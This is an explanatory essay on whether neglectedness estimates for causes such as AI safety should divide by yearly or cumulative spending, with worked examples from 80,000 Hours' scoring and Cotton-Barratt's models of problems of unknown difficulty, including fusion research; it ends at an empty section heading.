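# Cumulative and annual measures of resources in AI safety neglectedness estimates

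## What a neglectedness estimate divides by

Neglectedness measures how few resources go to a problem. Grantmakers and career advisers use it to judge where another dollar or worker would do the most good, because they expect help to matter more where there is little of it. An estimator divides by the resources the problem already has, counting either those used this year or all those used so far.

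If two fields each spend $100 million a year, a donor who adds $1 million raises annual spending by 1% in either field, so on a yearly count the two are equally neglected. But if the first field has spent at that rate for thirty years and the second for one, the first has spent $3 billion in total and the second $100 million. The same gift raises the older field's total by about 0.03% and the newer field's by 1%, so on a cumulative count the newer field is thirty times as neglected.

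The choice between cumulative and annual measures matters for AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The field is young and has grown quickly, and people often cite its small size when urging others to join.

### The three factors

Neglectedness is one of three factors, along with scale and tractability. Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources, usually a doubling, would solve. According to *ITN framework*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, EA Forum, Holden Karnofsky developed the first version of the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs. This project of the charity evaluator GiveWell later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute,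 wrote the formal version in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, adopted it.

Coefficient Giving applies the framework loosely. According to its *Strategic cause selection*, the grantmaker asks whether a cause already receives adequate attention and resources, without specifying a unit or a period. Over the past decade, its staff have come to give scale more weight than the other two factors. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes the same approach using lead poisoning as the example. Lead poisoning causes a lot of harm, public and philanthropic funders do relatively little about it, and early evidence suggests that workable remedies exist. A funder can reason this way without choosing between a yearly and a cumulative count.

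Cotton-Barratt's version requires numbers. Its three ratios are:

- Scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar (or extra person)

Multiplying the three ratios gives the good done per extra dollar, because the middle terms cancel. "Percentage of the problem solved" is the denominator of the first ratio and the numerator of the second, and "percentage increase in resources" is the denominator of the second and the numerator of the third.

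Suppose that solving 1% of some problem would give people 10,000 more years of healthy life, and that a 1% increase in resources would solve 0.05% of it. If the field has $100 million, a $1 million gift is a 1% increase and buys 10,000 × 0.05 × 1 = 500 healthy years, at $2,000 each. If the field instead has the older field's $3 billion and the other two numbers stay the same, the gift is a 0.033% increase and buys about 17 healthy years, at $60,000 each.

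The second calculation leaves the other numbers unchanged, which is a mistake, or at least an assumption that needs a defence. Because the resource term cancels, the algebra works with any count of resources, provided that the estimator uses the same count for tractability and neglectedness. One percent of $3 billion is $30 million, which should solve far more of the problem than $1 million does. An estimator who switches to the cumulative count and re-estimates tractability to match should get back to roughly 500 healthy years. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* contains the same argument about whether to count groups that help with a problem unintentionally: either method should lead to about the same answer if the estimator applies it consistently to both factors.

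In practice, few people re-estimate tractability. 80,000 Hours describes it as typically the hardest factor to score, and its staff usually rely on judgement when a problem calls for new techniques. Writers also quote neglectedness alone, as when they compare the number of people in two fields, which leaves no tractability figure to correct for the choice of count.

### Why other people's resources matter

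The framework counts what others are doing because of diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so as a problem absorbs more resources, each further unit achieves less. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a chapter of its 2026 career guide, gives two examples from global health. The charity Malaria Consortium sends treatments first to the regions where malaria is most common and medicine scarcest, so treatments bought with extra money go to places with less malaria and save fewer lives. The other example spans decades. Wider childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 dollars. Today's cheapest life-saving programmes cost around $3,000 per life, because organisations such as Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries, have largely taken up the vaccination opportunities.

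Diminishing returns arise differently in these two cases. Malaria Consortium meets them within a single round of spending, so what matters is how much money it has to spend at one time. In the vaccination case, a donor today has worse options because of what other donors bought years ago.

80,000 Hours considers logarithmic returns the most plausible shape, meaning that each doubling of resources yields the same additional progress. If resources rise from r₀ to r, the progress gained is k × ln(r/r₀), where k is a constant for the problem, and the next dollar adds k/r. If two fields have a similar k, the one with ten times the resources therefore gets about a tenth as much progress from the next dollar, which is why a neglectedness estimate can divide by resources. But r has to be the measure of resources on which returns are logarithmic, and the formula doesn't determine whether that is one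 year's budget or the total of all budgets so far.

The evidence for this exact shape is not strong. 80,000 Hours says that returns might diminish faster or slightly slower, and that they can increase inside organisations or in a field of fewer than a hundred people. According to the EA Forum entry, William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder dealt with problems that have constant or increasing returns by replacing neglectedness with a factor they called leverage, which describes how existing work changes the cost-effectiveness of more work. A field may also be small for good reasons, so 80,000 Hours treats neglect as promising only where others have stayed away for bad ones, such as placing little value on future generations.

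### Stock and flow

Economists distinguish a flow, which is an amount per unit of time, from a stock, which is an amount that has built up. A car's speedometer measures a flow, and its odometer measures a stock. A new car and an old one may both be travelling at 100 kilometres per hour when their odometers read 100 and 300,000 kilometres, so speed is a poor guide to how worn their engines are.

The flow (R) is the resources people spend on a problem per year, and the stock (z) is the total they have spent on it so far, including on work that has since lost its value. The two fields in the opening example have the same R, $100 million per year, but z is $3 billion in one and $100 million in the other. The ratio of z to R depends on a field's age and how fast its spending has grown.

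As a measure of effort, a headcount is a flow, because 1,000 full-time equivalents (people working full time, or part-timers who add up to them) do 1,000 person-years of work each year. It is easy to mistake for a stock because it counts people at one moment. The corresponding stock would be all the person-years ever worked in the field, including those of people who have left.

### How published estimates count

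80,000 Hours asks, under the heading of neglectedness, "How many people, or dollars, are currently being dedicated to solving the problem?" It turns the answer into a score between 0 and 12. Three of the seven rows are these:

| Score | Direct annual spending | Full-time staff | Active supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $10 million | 100 | 100,000 |
| 6 | $100 million | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 4 | $1 billion | 10,000 | 10 million |

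The scale is logarithmic, so a problem that scores two points higher is ten times as neglected. If the columns give different scores, 80,000 Hours uses the lowest, since most of the resources will be of the kind that column measures. A problem with $1 billion a year and 1,000 full-time staff thus scores 4. 80,000 Hours also assumes that any problem receives at least $1 million, unless it has searched thoroughly.

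Both $100 million fields from the opening example score 6. If the same logarithmic scale measured cumulative spending, a thirtyfold difference would put them almost exactly three points apart. 80,000 Hours treats a difference of three points or less between two problems' total scores as a close call and a difference of four or more as reasonably reliable, so age alone could separate two fields by about the most that still counts as a close call. The framework has no score for a field's age. 80,000 Hours does note that some problems will receive much more effort in future than others, and says it has no general solution to this difficulty.

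Writers on AI risk have also mostly counted flows. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord put total spending on reducing existential risk from advanced AI in the tens of millions of dollars, compared with billions on making AI more capable. He gave no period for the AI figures, but the comparisons around them are yearly: the $1.4 million annual budget of the body that oversees the ban on biological weapons, and the world's annual spending on ice cream. His dollar figures are now out of date.

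80,000 Hours' current profile of the problem, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, argues that it is neglected by counting the people who work on it. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working on catastrophic AI risks in 2022, cites a 2025 analysis that found 1,100, and believes the true number is now a few thousand, since the 2025 count covered only organisations that label their work AI safety. The profile compares these figures with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of a single environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy. All of these figures count people at work at a given time, so they are flows rather than totals of the work done since the field began. The comparison with the Nature Conservancy therefore leaves out the decades of work that environmental organisations have already done.

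The dollar figures in 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the next chapter of the career guide, are harder to classify as annual or cumulative. A chart compares $1 billion for AI alignment and control with $10 billion for catastrophic pandemics, $100 billion for climate change and $1.7 trillion for welfare in the United States. 80,000 Hours labels only the welfare figure "annual" and describes the other three as order-of-magnitude estimates of investment in each problem, with the AI and pandemic figures deliberately set high. These three are much more likely to be annual than cumulative, because the climate spending that the chapter cites elsewhere is per year and it would make no sense to compare a cumulative total for AI with one year of welfare payments.

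The same chapter has one cumulative count. 80,000 Hours tells readers who change career that they could be among the first 10,000 people to help with the transition to advanced AI. "First" implies a running total, which still includes someone who worked on the problem ten years ago and then left.

In its advice on comparing problems, 80,000 Hours tells readers to estimate people and funding, and also to consider how many years others have been working on each problem. The movement to reduce the risk of nuclear war dates from the 1950s, while efforts on AI risk are much more recent. In a note, 80,000 Hours accepts that the relevant period differs by problem. For malaria nets it is two years of spending, and for a malaria vaccine it is the entire history of research. The scoring table predates that note and does not make this distinction. 80,000 Hours justifies the table by observing that returns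 diminish after "a large amount of resources have been dedicated to a problem", which describes a cumulative total, but the table scores money by direct annual spending.

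## How the yearly figure and the running total are related

A field's stock is the sum of its yearly flows, so anyone who knows how its spending has grown can work out one from the other. The simplest case is a field that has always grown at the same rate. If it spends R this year and its spending grows by f each year, it spent R/(1+f) last year, R/(1+f)² the year before, and so on. The stock is the sum of the series:

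z = R + R/(1+f) + R/(1+f)² + … = R(1+f)/f

Cotton-Barratt used this conversion in an essay on how to value research, and noted that R/f is a good approximation when f is small. It is too low by exactly R, because it counts spending only up to the end of last year. This year's spending is a small share of the total in a slow-growing field with decades of spending behind it, but half the total in a field that doubles every year.

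Both fields in the opening example spent a constant $100 million a year. If their budgets had instead grown to $100 million this year, at 10% a year in one field and 100% in the other, their stocks would be $1,100 million and $200 million. The table shows the stock at several growth rates for a field that spends $100 million this year.

| Yearly growth | Stock | Share of the stock spent this year |
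|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2,100 million | 5% |
| 10% | $1,100 million | 9% |
| 20% | $600 million | 17% |
| 50% | $300 million | 33% |
| 100% | $200 million | 50% |

The formula assumes that the field has been growing forever. Real fields have a first year, so the formula overstates their running total, and the slower the growth, the larger the error. A ten-year-old field that has grown by 10% a year to reach $100 million a year has spent about $676 million, while the formula gives $1,100 million. If the field had doubled every year instead, it would have spent $199.8 million, and the formula would give $200 million, because the years before its founding would have added very little. With no growth, the formula divides by zero, and the running total is the yearly budget times the number of years.

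Growth is also rarely steady. Suppose a field spent $20 million a year for 25 years and then jumped to $100 million this year. Its running total is $600 million, but an estimator who assumed steady growth at the latest rate, 400%, would get $125 million. Adding up the past budgets is safer when they are available.

### When the two counts disagree

Cotton-Barratt points out that under steady growth, the stock grows at the same rate as the flow. The ratio of stock to flow therefore stays at (1+f)/f, where f is the annual growth rate. If two fields grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes are the same by either measure. For example, if both grow by 10% a year and one spends $100 million this year while the other spends $20 million, their stocks are $1,100 million and $220 million. The smaller field is five times as neglected by either measure, so this year's budgets are enough to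 compare the two.

Yearly and cumulative spending can give different comparisons of neglectedness only if the fields have different growth histories. For example, suppose a slow-growing field spends $100 million a year and has grown by 10% annually, while a fast-growing field spends $300 million a year and has doubled annually. The slow-growing field is three times as neglected by yearly spending. But its cumulative spending is $1,100 million, compared with $600 million for the fast-growing field, so the fast-growing field is almost twice as neglected by that measure. On a logarithmic scale like that of 80,000 Hours, where a tenfold difference is worth two points, the slow-growing field scores about one point higher using yearly spending and about half a point lower using cumulative spending.

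Switching from flow to stock always makes young and fast-growing fields look more neglected relative to old and slow-growing ones, because they have accumulated less spending for each dollar they spend today. This doesn't always reverse the ranking. If the fast field spent $2 billion a year, its stock would be $4 billion, and it would be the less neglected of the two by either measure.

*ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to back-of-the-envelope calculations using importance, tractability and neglectedness, treats neglectedness as depending on all the investment a problem has received so far. Since nobody can add up all of it, people compare "slices", such as the money spent in the United States in 2023. A slice can mislead if investment in one of the problems is growing or falling quickly, because that year then makes up an unusual share of the problem's total. According to the guide,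 such comparisons are safer between problems of a similar type, whose funding tends to fluctuate in similar ways.

### Matching tractability to the count

A different ranking by neglectedness need not mean a different ranking by value per dollar, because the resource term cancels. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a draft post from 2025, restates the cancellation in calculus, with G for good done, P for the share of the problem solved and X for resources:

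dG/d$ = dG/dP × dP/dX × dX/d$

By the chain rule, the left-hand side is the good done by the next dollar, whatever X measures. Switching X from the annual flow R to the cumulative stock z divides the gift's percentage of X by z/R and multiplies the good done by each one-percent increase in X by the same factor.

If a field's spending has long grown by 20% a year and is now $100 million a year, its running total is about $600 million. A gift of $6 million is 6% of the yearly figure but 1% of the running total. If returns are logarithmic in the running total, and doubling it would solve 10% of the problem, then raising it from $600 million to $606 million would solve 10% × log₂(606/600), or about 0.14% of the problem.

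An estimator who uses the yearly figure has to work out how much of the problem a 1% larger budget this year would solve. That 1% is $1 million, which would solve about 0.024% of the problem under the same assumptions. The gift is six times as large, so it would solve about 0.14%, the same as before.

The estimate will be wrong if the tractability judgement comes from one count and the percentage increase from the other. Suppose the estimator asks an expert how much of the problem "a doubling of resources" would solve. The expert thinks of everything the field has ever done and says 10%. The estimator then finds that the gift would raise this year's budget by 6%, and calculates 10% × log₂(1.06), or 0.84% of the problem. This is almost six times too high. The reverse mistake is to take the 0.024% that a 1% larger yearly budget would solve and apply it to a gift that is 1% of the stock, which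 understates the gift's effect about sixfold.

Some estimates judge the value of a percentage increase in the running total but then measure a gift as a percentage of the yearly figure. For small gifts, this overstates value per dollar by a factor of z/R, the running total divided by the yearly figure. The mistake would not affect rankings if this ratio were the same in every field, but it is 11 in a field that grows by 10% a year and 2 in a field that doubles every year. The slower field's value per dollar is therefore overstated 5.5 times as much as the faster field's.

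### Doubling for one year and doubling for good

"Doubling the field" can mean several things. If funders double the example field's budget for this year only, they add $100 million, and the total at the end of the year is $700 million instead of $600 million. Under logarithmic returns, this solves about 2.2% of the problem, compared with 10% for doubling the stock, because log₂(7/6) is about 0.22. But it costs only a sixth as much, so each dollar achieves a little more.

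A permanent doubling is a much bigger commitment. Suppose the field's budget would otherwise have kept growing by 20% a year, and funders instead provide twice the planned amount every year from now on. This adds about $744 million over the first five years. By then the running total is about 1.6 times what it would have been, and the extra progress is 0.68 of what doubling the total would yield. After ten years, that fraction is 0.88. It approaches 1 but never reaches it, because the increase doesn't double what the field had already spent. These figures depend on projected budgets and assume that old work is worth as much as new work.

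So a tractability judgement about "twice the annual spending" could refer to 0.22 of a doubling of the total or to almost a full doubling. The ambiguity is worse with headcounts. A funder can easily give a large sum once, but people who imagine a field with twice as many researchers probably imagine those researchers staying for years. If they judge tractability on that assumption and then divide by this year's person-years, they attribute the results of many years of work to a single year.

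### Whether neglectedness adds anything

Some critics think the resource term is useless because it cancels out. Cooper (2017), in *Against neglectedness*, argued that the middle terms could be anything if they cancel. For example, the good done per dollar also equals the good done per dragon in Westeros, the setting of *Game of Thrones*, multiplied by the number of dragons in Westeros per dollar.

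Cooper also objected that the percentage increase in resources depends on earlier giving. A gift of $100 to a charity that has already received $100,000 raises its resources by 0.1%, while a gift of $200 to one that has received $1 million raises them by only 0.02%. This example uses a stock, because it counts everything given before. Staff at 80,000 Hours replied that their solvability factor is an elasticity, meaning it relates progress to a percentage change in resources. Cooper answered that relabelling the factor did not affect the criticism.

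Wiebe's *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* drops the percentage increase and defines tractability as the share of the problem that an extra dollar solves. Multiplying this by scale gives the good done per dollar, so anyone who already knows tractability in this sense doesn't need a separate figure for neglectedness.

I think this is correct as algebra, but it doesn't remove the choice between stock and flow.

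Wiebe still uses the amount of resources, called "crowdedness", to locate a problem on its curve of diminishing returns. The curve's horizontal axis is the money allocated to the problem, which could be either the yearly figure or the running total.

Wiebe also argues that more money implies a lower value for the next dollar only if other things are equal. A donor may pass over mass immunisation because governments and the Gates Foundation already fund it, but the next dollar there could still do more good than a dollar for an obscure problem. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* makes the same argument about diminishing returns in general. Under logarithmic returns, where the next dollar yields k/r, a problem with ten times the resources of another but twenty times the k gets twice as much progress from that dollar, even though returns diminish in both.

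Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, accepts that idealised definitions make the product of the three factors equal to expected value, but doubts that people apply the factors that way. A donor wants to know whether more resources would fund promising work. The number of people or dollars already on the problem is easier to measure, but for Oesterheld it matters only as a proxy for that. It is difficult to estimate the value of the next dollar from this proxy because curves of diminishing returns differ in scale and shape. This difficulty affects both the running total and the yearly figure, so neither a stock of $600 million nor a flow of $100 million a year directly measures the next dollar's value.

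These criticisms are not decisive, because estimators usually don't know what the next dollar would achieve. Few could say what share of a problem like AI alignment another $1,000 would solve. In practice, they assume that tractability is roughly similar across problems and attribute most of the difference between problems to scale and neglectedness.

*ITN 201* describes a rule of thumb that most problems fall within a hundredfold range of tractability. If a problem is ten times less tractable than a typical one, it takes ten doublings of resources, or about a thousand times as much, to make as much progress as one doubling makes on the typical problem. A thousandfold increase would probably solve most of any ordinary problem that people can solve at all, so few such problems should be much less tractable than this.

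Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar conclusion with a formula. If p is the chance of solving the problem by the time total spending has risen from z to y, tractability is p/ln(y/z). A 50% chance of success by ten times today's total gives a tractability of 0.22, and the same chance by a thousand times today's total gives 0.07. A hundredfold difference in how much work may be needed therefore changes tractability by a factor of three, while a hundredfold difference in resources changes neglectedness by a factor of a hundred.

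Neither argument covers every problem. Cotton-Barratt excludes problems that are probably impossible to solve, such as building a perpetual motion machine, and *ITN 201* warns against applying the rule when current methods could solve only a small part of a broad problem.

Even where it is reasonable to assume that doubling resources solves the same share of the problem in different fields, the assumption can't hold for both annual and cumulative spending if the fields grow at different rates. Suppose it holds for cumulative spending, and that spending grows by 10% a year in one field and doubles every year in another. Doubling this year's budget raises cumulative spending by an eleventh in the slow field and by half in the fast one. On a log scale, these increases are 0.13 and 0.58 of a doubling, respectively. An estimator who gives both fields the same tractability and divides by annual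 spending therefore undervalues the next dollar in the fast field by a factor of 5.5 relative to the slow one.

The error is reversed if progress depends on each year's budget, as it does when a charity sends malaria treatments to the worst-affected regions first. If the two fields are equally tractable, doubling a year's budget then achieves the same in both, and dividing by the running total overvalues the faster-growing field by the same factor of 5.5.

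## When to divide by past spending and when by annual spending

People need to solve some problems only once, such as building an economical fusion reactor or proving the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes). Either divisor can be right for such a problem, even though what matters is the total work people have done on it. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, derived both divisors from one model of these problems. Dividing by total past spending is right for a funder who is deciding whether to spend a dollar this year or next, and dividing by annual spending is right for a donor whose dollar would otherwise never reach the problem.

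The model applies to problems whose difficulty people can't guess even to the nearest factor of ten. Research questions are the central case, though Cotton-Barratt thinks lobbying for a systemic change might also qualify. Giving every child a laptop doesn't qualify, because people could estimate the cost fairly well, even if it's high.

### The chance that the next dollar is enough

Suppose a problem has a difficulty D, which is the total amount of resources that will solve it. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and the whole solution arrives when the total reaches D. Nobody knows D, so an estimator spreads belief over a range, from the smallest amount that could plausibly be enough (x) to the largest (y). Cotton-Barratt proposes a log-uniform spread, which gives every doubling within the range the same probability. D is then as likely to lie between $100 million and $200 million as between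 $1 billion and $2 billion. He calls this the box model, because the distribution looks like a box on a logarithmic scale. The chance that a field succeeds by the time it has spent z is

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

The slope of this curve, 1/(z ln(y/x)), is the chance that the dollar after z solves the problem, as judged before any work begins. An estimator who knows that the field has already spent z and failed can rule out every difficulty below z. Dividing the slope by the chance of having failed so far, which is ln(y/z)/ln(y/x), gives

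chance that the next dollar solves the problem = 1 / (z ln(y/z))

If a field has spent $100 million (z) without success and y is $10 billion, then ln(y/z) is 4.6 and the next $1 million has a 0.22% chance of solving the problem. If the field has spent $1 billion and y is $100 billion, the chance is 0.022%.

Some problems have no solution. In the discussion below the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt advises multiplying by the probability that a solution exists. More generally, if p is the chance of success as the total grows from z to y, the next dollar's chance of success is k/z, where k = p/ln(y/z) is the tractability term from his three-factor formula.

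Within a single problem, the chance falls more slowly than 1/z because the gap between z and y shrinks. In the $10 billion example, raising the total from $100 million to $1 billion cuts the next million's chance of success about fivefold, to 0.043%. Once the total passes 37% of y, the chance rises, because the box has a hard edge and success has to come before it. This rise is an artefact of the box, and few people would believe it about a real problem.

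A Pareto distribution has no such edge. It follows from assuming complete ignorance of the problem's scale, and it gives the next dollar a chance of success of α/z, where the constant α sets how likely very high difficulties are. Cotton-Barratt says that Fallenstein and Mennen proposed it for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. If α is set to 0.22, the next dollar has the same chance as in a box that ends at a hundred times current spending. The chance of success by the next doubling is then 14%, compared with 15% in the box. By a hundred times current spending it is 63%, while the box makes success certain. The two models' results differ widely at much higher levels of spending but hardly at all for the next dollar, and both models divide by the stock. Cotton-Barratt suspects that people find it easier to judge where the box ends than to choose α.

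### One funder choosing when to spend

A funder who expects to be the only one working on a problem can spend a dollar on research today or save it and spend it on the same research next year. Cotton-Barratt assumes that money can move freely between the two years, which is less true of researchers' time. He also assumes that the value of extra research has a single peak over time, so the funder only has to compare this year with next year.

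Spending the dollar today adds k/z to the chance of having a solution this year. If B is the benefit of having the solution for one year, this is worth kB/z. Waiting earns a year's interest, i. The total amount of research is the same by the end of next year either way, so nothing after that affects the choice. The funder should spend today if kB/z is greater than i, and should stop adding money when the stock reaches

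z = kB/i

If the interest rate is 3% and k is 1/15, which corresponds to roughly a 50% chance of success by a thousand times current spending, the funder should keep spending until the total is about twice the yearly benefit of a solution.

In kB/z, B is the scale of the problem, k its tractability and 1/z its neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three-factor framework, and he took the match as some evidence for it. He also warned that the single-funder case is generally the wrong perspective for people choosing between causes. It suits a specialised problem with only one funder, or someone weighing the costs and benefits to society as a whole.

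### An extra dollar on top of other people's money

Most donors give to fields that other people also fund, and if they don't give to one field, they give to another. So if a field doesn't get a donor's dollar now, it won't get that dollar later either.

Let R(n) be what other people will spend on the problem in year n. If their spending would have reached D in that year, an extra dollar given today leaves them one dollar less to spend, so the solution comes 1/R(n) of a year sooner. If they spend $5 billion that year, a gift of $5 million brings the solution forward by a thousandth of a year, or nearly nine hours. Each extra dollar is therefore worth B(n)/R(n), where B(n) is the present value of one year's benefit at that time. Since nobody knows when the solution will come, the estimator multiplies B(n)/R(n) by p(n), the chance that it comes in year n, and adds up the results for all years.

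To turn this sum into a formula that people can use, Cotton-Barratt made these assumptions:

- Other funders spend the same amounts whether or not the donor gives.
- The solution arrives all at once, and its value in any year doesn't depend on how long people have already had it.
- Spending has grown at a steady rate f and will continue to, so R(n) = R(0)(1+f)ⁿ.
- Difficulty follows the box model, from z up to y.
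- A year's benefit has the same present value whenever it comes, as it would if the benefit grew fast enough to offset the discount rate.

Under these assumptions, the running total reaches y after N = ln(y/z)/ln(1+f) years. Each year covers an equal slice of the logarithmic scale, which makes the yearly chance of success constant at p/N. The value of an extra dollar is then

(p/N) × (B/R(0)) × [1 + 1/(1+f) + 1/(1+f)² + … + 1/(1+f)ᴺ⁻¹]

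When f is small and N is large, the sum in brackets is close to 1/f, and p/N is close to pf/ln(y/z). The growth rate cancels, leaving

pB / (R(0) ln(y/z)) = kB/R(0)

A faster-growing field finds the solution sooner, but by then it is spending so much that a dollar spent earlier changes the date of the solution less.

The extra dollar has a second, usually smaller benefit. When the field finds the solution, somebody has a dollar left over that would otherwise have gone to the problem. Cotton-Barratt multiplies that dollar by a factor V for how well its owner will use it, for example 0.8, and discounts it for the time until then. The benefit is approximately pVf/(i ln(y/z)). If spending grows at the rate of interest, with p at 0.5 and y/z at 100, this is about 9 cents. He expects that including this benefit will rarely change an estimate by more than a factor of two.

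### Why the two divisors differ

The single-funder formula is kB/z and the external-funder formula is kB/R(0), so they differ by a factor of z/R(0). Under steady growth at an annual rate f, this ratio is (1+f)/f, so for a field growing by 3% a year, the two answers differ by a factor of about 34.

The gap comes from the years after this one. An extra dollar stays in the running total. This year it raises the chance of having a solution by k/z, which is worth kB/z. Next year the total has grown to (1+f)z, but the dollar is still part of it and raises the chance of having a solution by k/((1+f)z). It does the same, by a little less, in every later year. Adding these up gives

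kB/z × [1 + 1/(1+f) + 1/(1+f)² + …] = kB/z × (1+f)/f = kB/R(0)

A funder who would otherwise have spent the dollar next year gains only the first term, because the running total would include the dollar from next year onward in either case. A donor who would otherwise have given nothing gains all the terms.

This also explains how a field can look neglected by one measure and crowded by the other. In the earlier comparison, one field spends $100 million a year after growing by 10% annually, and the other spends $300 million a year after doubling annually. Suppose both have the same k and B and keep growing at their past rates.

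| Year | Slow field's total | Fast field's total | Value of the extra dollar in the fast field, relative to the slow field |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | $1,100 million | $600 million | 1.8 |
| Next year | $1,210 million | $1,200 million | 1.0 |
| In two years | $1,331 million | $2,400 million | 0.55 |
| In three years | $1,464 million | $4,800 million | 0.31 |

An extra dollar does more in the fast field this year. That advantage is gone by next year, and the fast field soon grows so large that the dollar hardly matters there. Summed over all years, the dollar does three times as much in the slow field, the same ratio that dividing by annual spending gives. A donor who will fund both fields therefore has more reason to fund the fast one early, but a donor who can fund only one should choose the slow one.

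People who use neglectedness to choose a cause are usually in the second position, so for one-off problems the model supports yearly counts such as the 80,000 Hours scoring table. The sum divides by what others will spend in the year the solution arrives, and this year's budget can stand in for that figure only because the formula assumes steady growth from it. Suppose two fields each spend $100 million this year, and one will stay at that level while the other jumps to $1 billion next year and stays there. If both have the same chance of eventual success, and success will come after this year, an extra dollar is worth ten times as much in the field that doesn't grow, even though this year's budgets make the two look equally neglected.

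### Fusion research under both formulas

*Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* applies the external-funder formula to nuclear fusion. A quick search put current spending at $1.5 billion a year, and the estimate raises this to $5 billion to allow for inputs other than money. The yearly benefit of cheap fusion is a guess of $1,000 billion, a little over 1% of the world economy. The last input is a 50% chance of success by the time the field has spent 100 times what it has spent so far, and the natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6. The result is

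(0.5 × $1,000 billion) / ($5 billion × 4.6) ≈ $22 for every extra dollar

The logarithm is there because the field will probably be larger when it succeeds. If fusion worked this year, an extra dollar would have brought forward a benefit of $1,000 billion a year by one five-billionth of a year, which is worth $200. Later success makes the dollar worth less:

| Total spending when fusion succeeds | Annual spending at that time | Value of an extra dollar given today |
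|---|---|---|
| Same as today | $5 billion | $200 |
| 10 times today's | $50 billion | $20 |
| 100 times today's | $500 billion | $2 |

The average over the whole range, with equal weight on every doubling, is about $43. Halving this for the 50% chance of success gives about $22.

The single-funder formula needs a running total, which the fusion estimate doesn't include. If spending had always grown by 3% a year, to take an illustrative rate, the stock would be $5 billion × 1.03/0.03, or about $172 billion. The formula then gives

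(0.5 × $1,000 billion) / ($172 billion × 4.6) ≈ $0.63 for every dollar

The $0.63 is what a funder gains by spending a dollar on fusion research this year instead of next year, so it should be compared with a year's interest, which is 3 cents at 3%. It does not mean that fusion research loses 37 cents on the dollar. The gain from spending now is 21 times the interest earned by waiting, and the gain from spending at all is 22 times the dollar spent, so under both formulas the world appears to spend too little on fusion. Errors arise when someone compares the $0.63 for one problem with the $22 for another, or judges both by whether they exceed one dollar. Cotton-Barratt expected his simplifying assumptions to put most estimates off by a factor of no more than two or three, but these two figures differ by a factor of 34.

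If growth were 20% a year, the stock would be only $30 billion, and the single-funder figure would rise to $3.62 while the external-funder figure stayed at $22. Spending would also reach 100 times today's total in 25 years, compared with about 156 years at 3% growth. *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates* restricts the formula to problems that people could plausibly solve within a decade or two, even if they probably won't. Fusion barely meets that condition at 3% growth, where the chance of success in the next twenty years is only about 6%.

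Past spending still enters the external-funder formula, through ln(y/z). Suppose two estimators agree that fusion has a 50% chance of success by a total of $17.2 trillion, but one thinks the field has spent $172 billion so far and the other thinks $344 billion. The first gets an external-funder value of $22 and the second gets $26, because a field that has spent more looks closer to its goal. In the single-funder formula, the higher spending figure lowers the value from $0.63 to $0.37. Not knowing a field's past spending therefore adds little error to the external-funder estimate.

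It is easy to use annual spending in that logarithm where cumulative spending belongs. One estimate posted in reply to the fusion example concerns lobbying for open borders. Its author guessed that the cause receives $5 billion a year and that $2,000 billion a year would be enough for a good chance of success, and so set y/z to 400. With a 30% chance of success and a benefit of $2.5 trillion a year, an extra dollar is worth about $25. But 400 is a ratio of annual budgets, while y and z are cumulative totals. The substitution is harmless if spending grows steadily, but if the money arrived in a sudden burst, the total would have grown much less than 400-fold.

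### Problems whose cost people can estimate

Cotton-Barratt calls his formulas "models-from-ignorance", and they hold only while we remain very uncertain about D. As a rough test, we should put no more than a 30% chance on D lying within any one tenfold range. A log-uniform distribution meets this condition only if it spans more than three powers of ten.

Covid-19 vaccines failed this test badly. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, so z was almost zero and, under the 1/z rule, the first few dollars would have been extraordinarily valuable. But raising the total from $1 million to $2 million could not have given the world an appreciable chance of ending the problem, because $2 million could not pay for delivering doses to billions of people. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might well have. Early spending can sometimes be worthwhile because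 it attracts later spending, but governments were obviously going to spend far more than $2 million on Covid vaccines anyway.

Cotton-Barratt describes two general versions of this failure. In the first, a task combines a puzzle of unknown difficulty with routine work that takes 1,000 units. Its total difficulty can't be below 1,000 and may well be close to it, so the early doublings achieve nothing and the ones around 1,000 achieve a lot. In the second, a slow, reliable method takes 100,000 units, but there is some hope of a shortcut. Returns are roughly logarithmic while people look for the shortcut, and success becomes very likely near 100,000.

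Logarithmic returns are best understood as an ignorance prior, the belief to start from when you know almost nothing about a problem's structure. People who know more should replace it. If they know the cost of solving the problem, past spending affects their estimate of an extra dollar's value mainly by determining how much remains to be paid. The argument that a dollar brings completion forward by 1/R(n) still works if R(n) is the projected budget near completion rather than the tiny budget at the start.

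Even for fusion, people know more than the box model allows. They know, for example, that another $100 will not produce a working reactor today. This knowledge is a serious problem for the single-funder formula, which counts only the chance of success in the coming year. It matters less for the external-funder formula, where most of an extra dollar's value can come from later years. If fusion has no chance of success in the next ten years and spending grows by 3% a year, spending a dollar now rather than next year gains nothing, but spending it now rather than never is still worth at least $16 of the original $22. In a field where spending grows by 20% a year, more than four-fifths of the value comes from the first ten years, so knowing that success is impossible in that period would remove most of the value.

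### Averaging over difficulty

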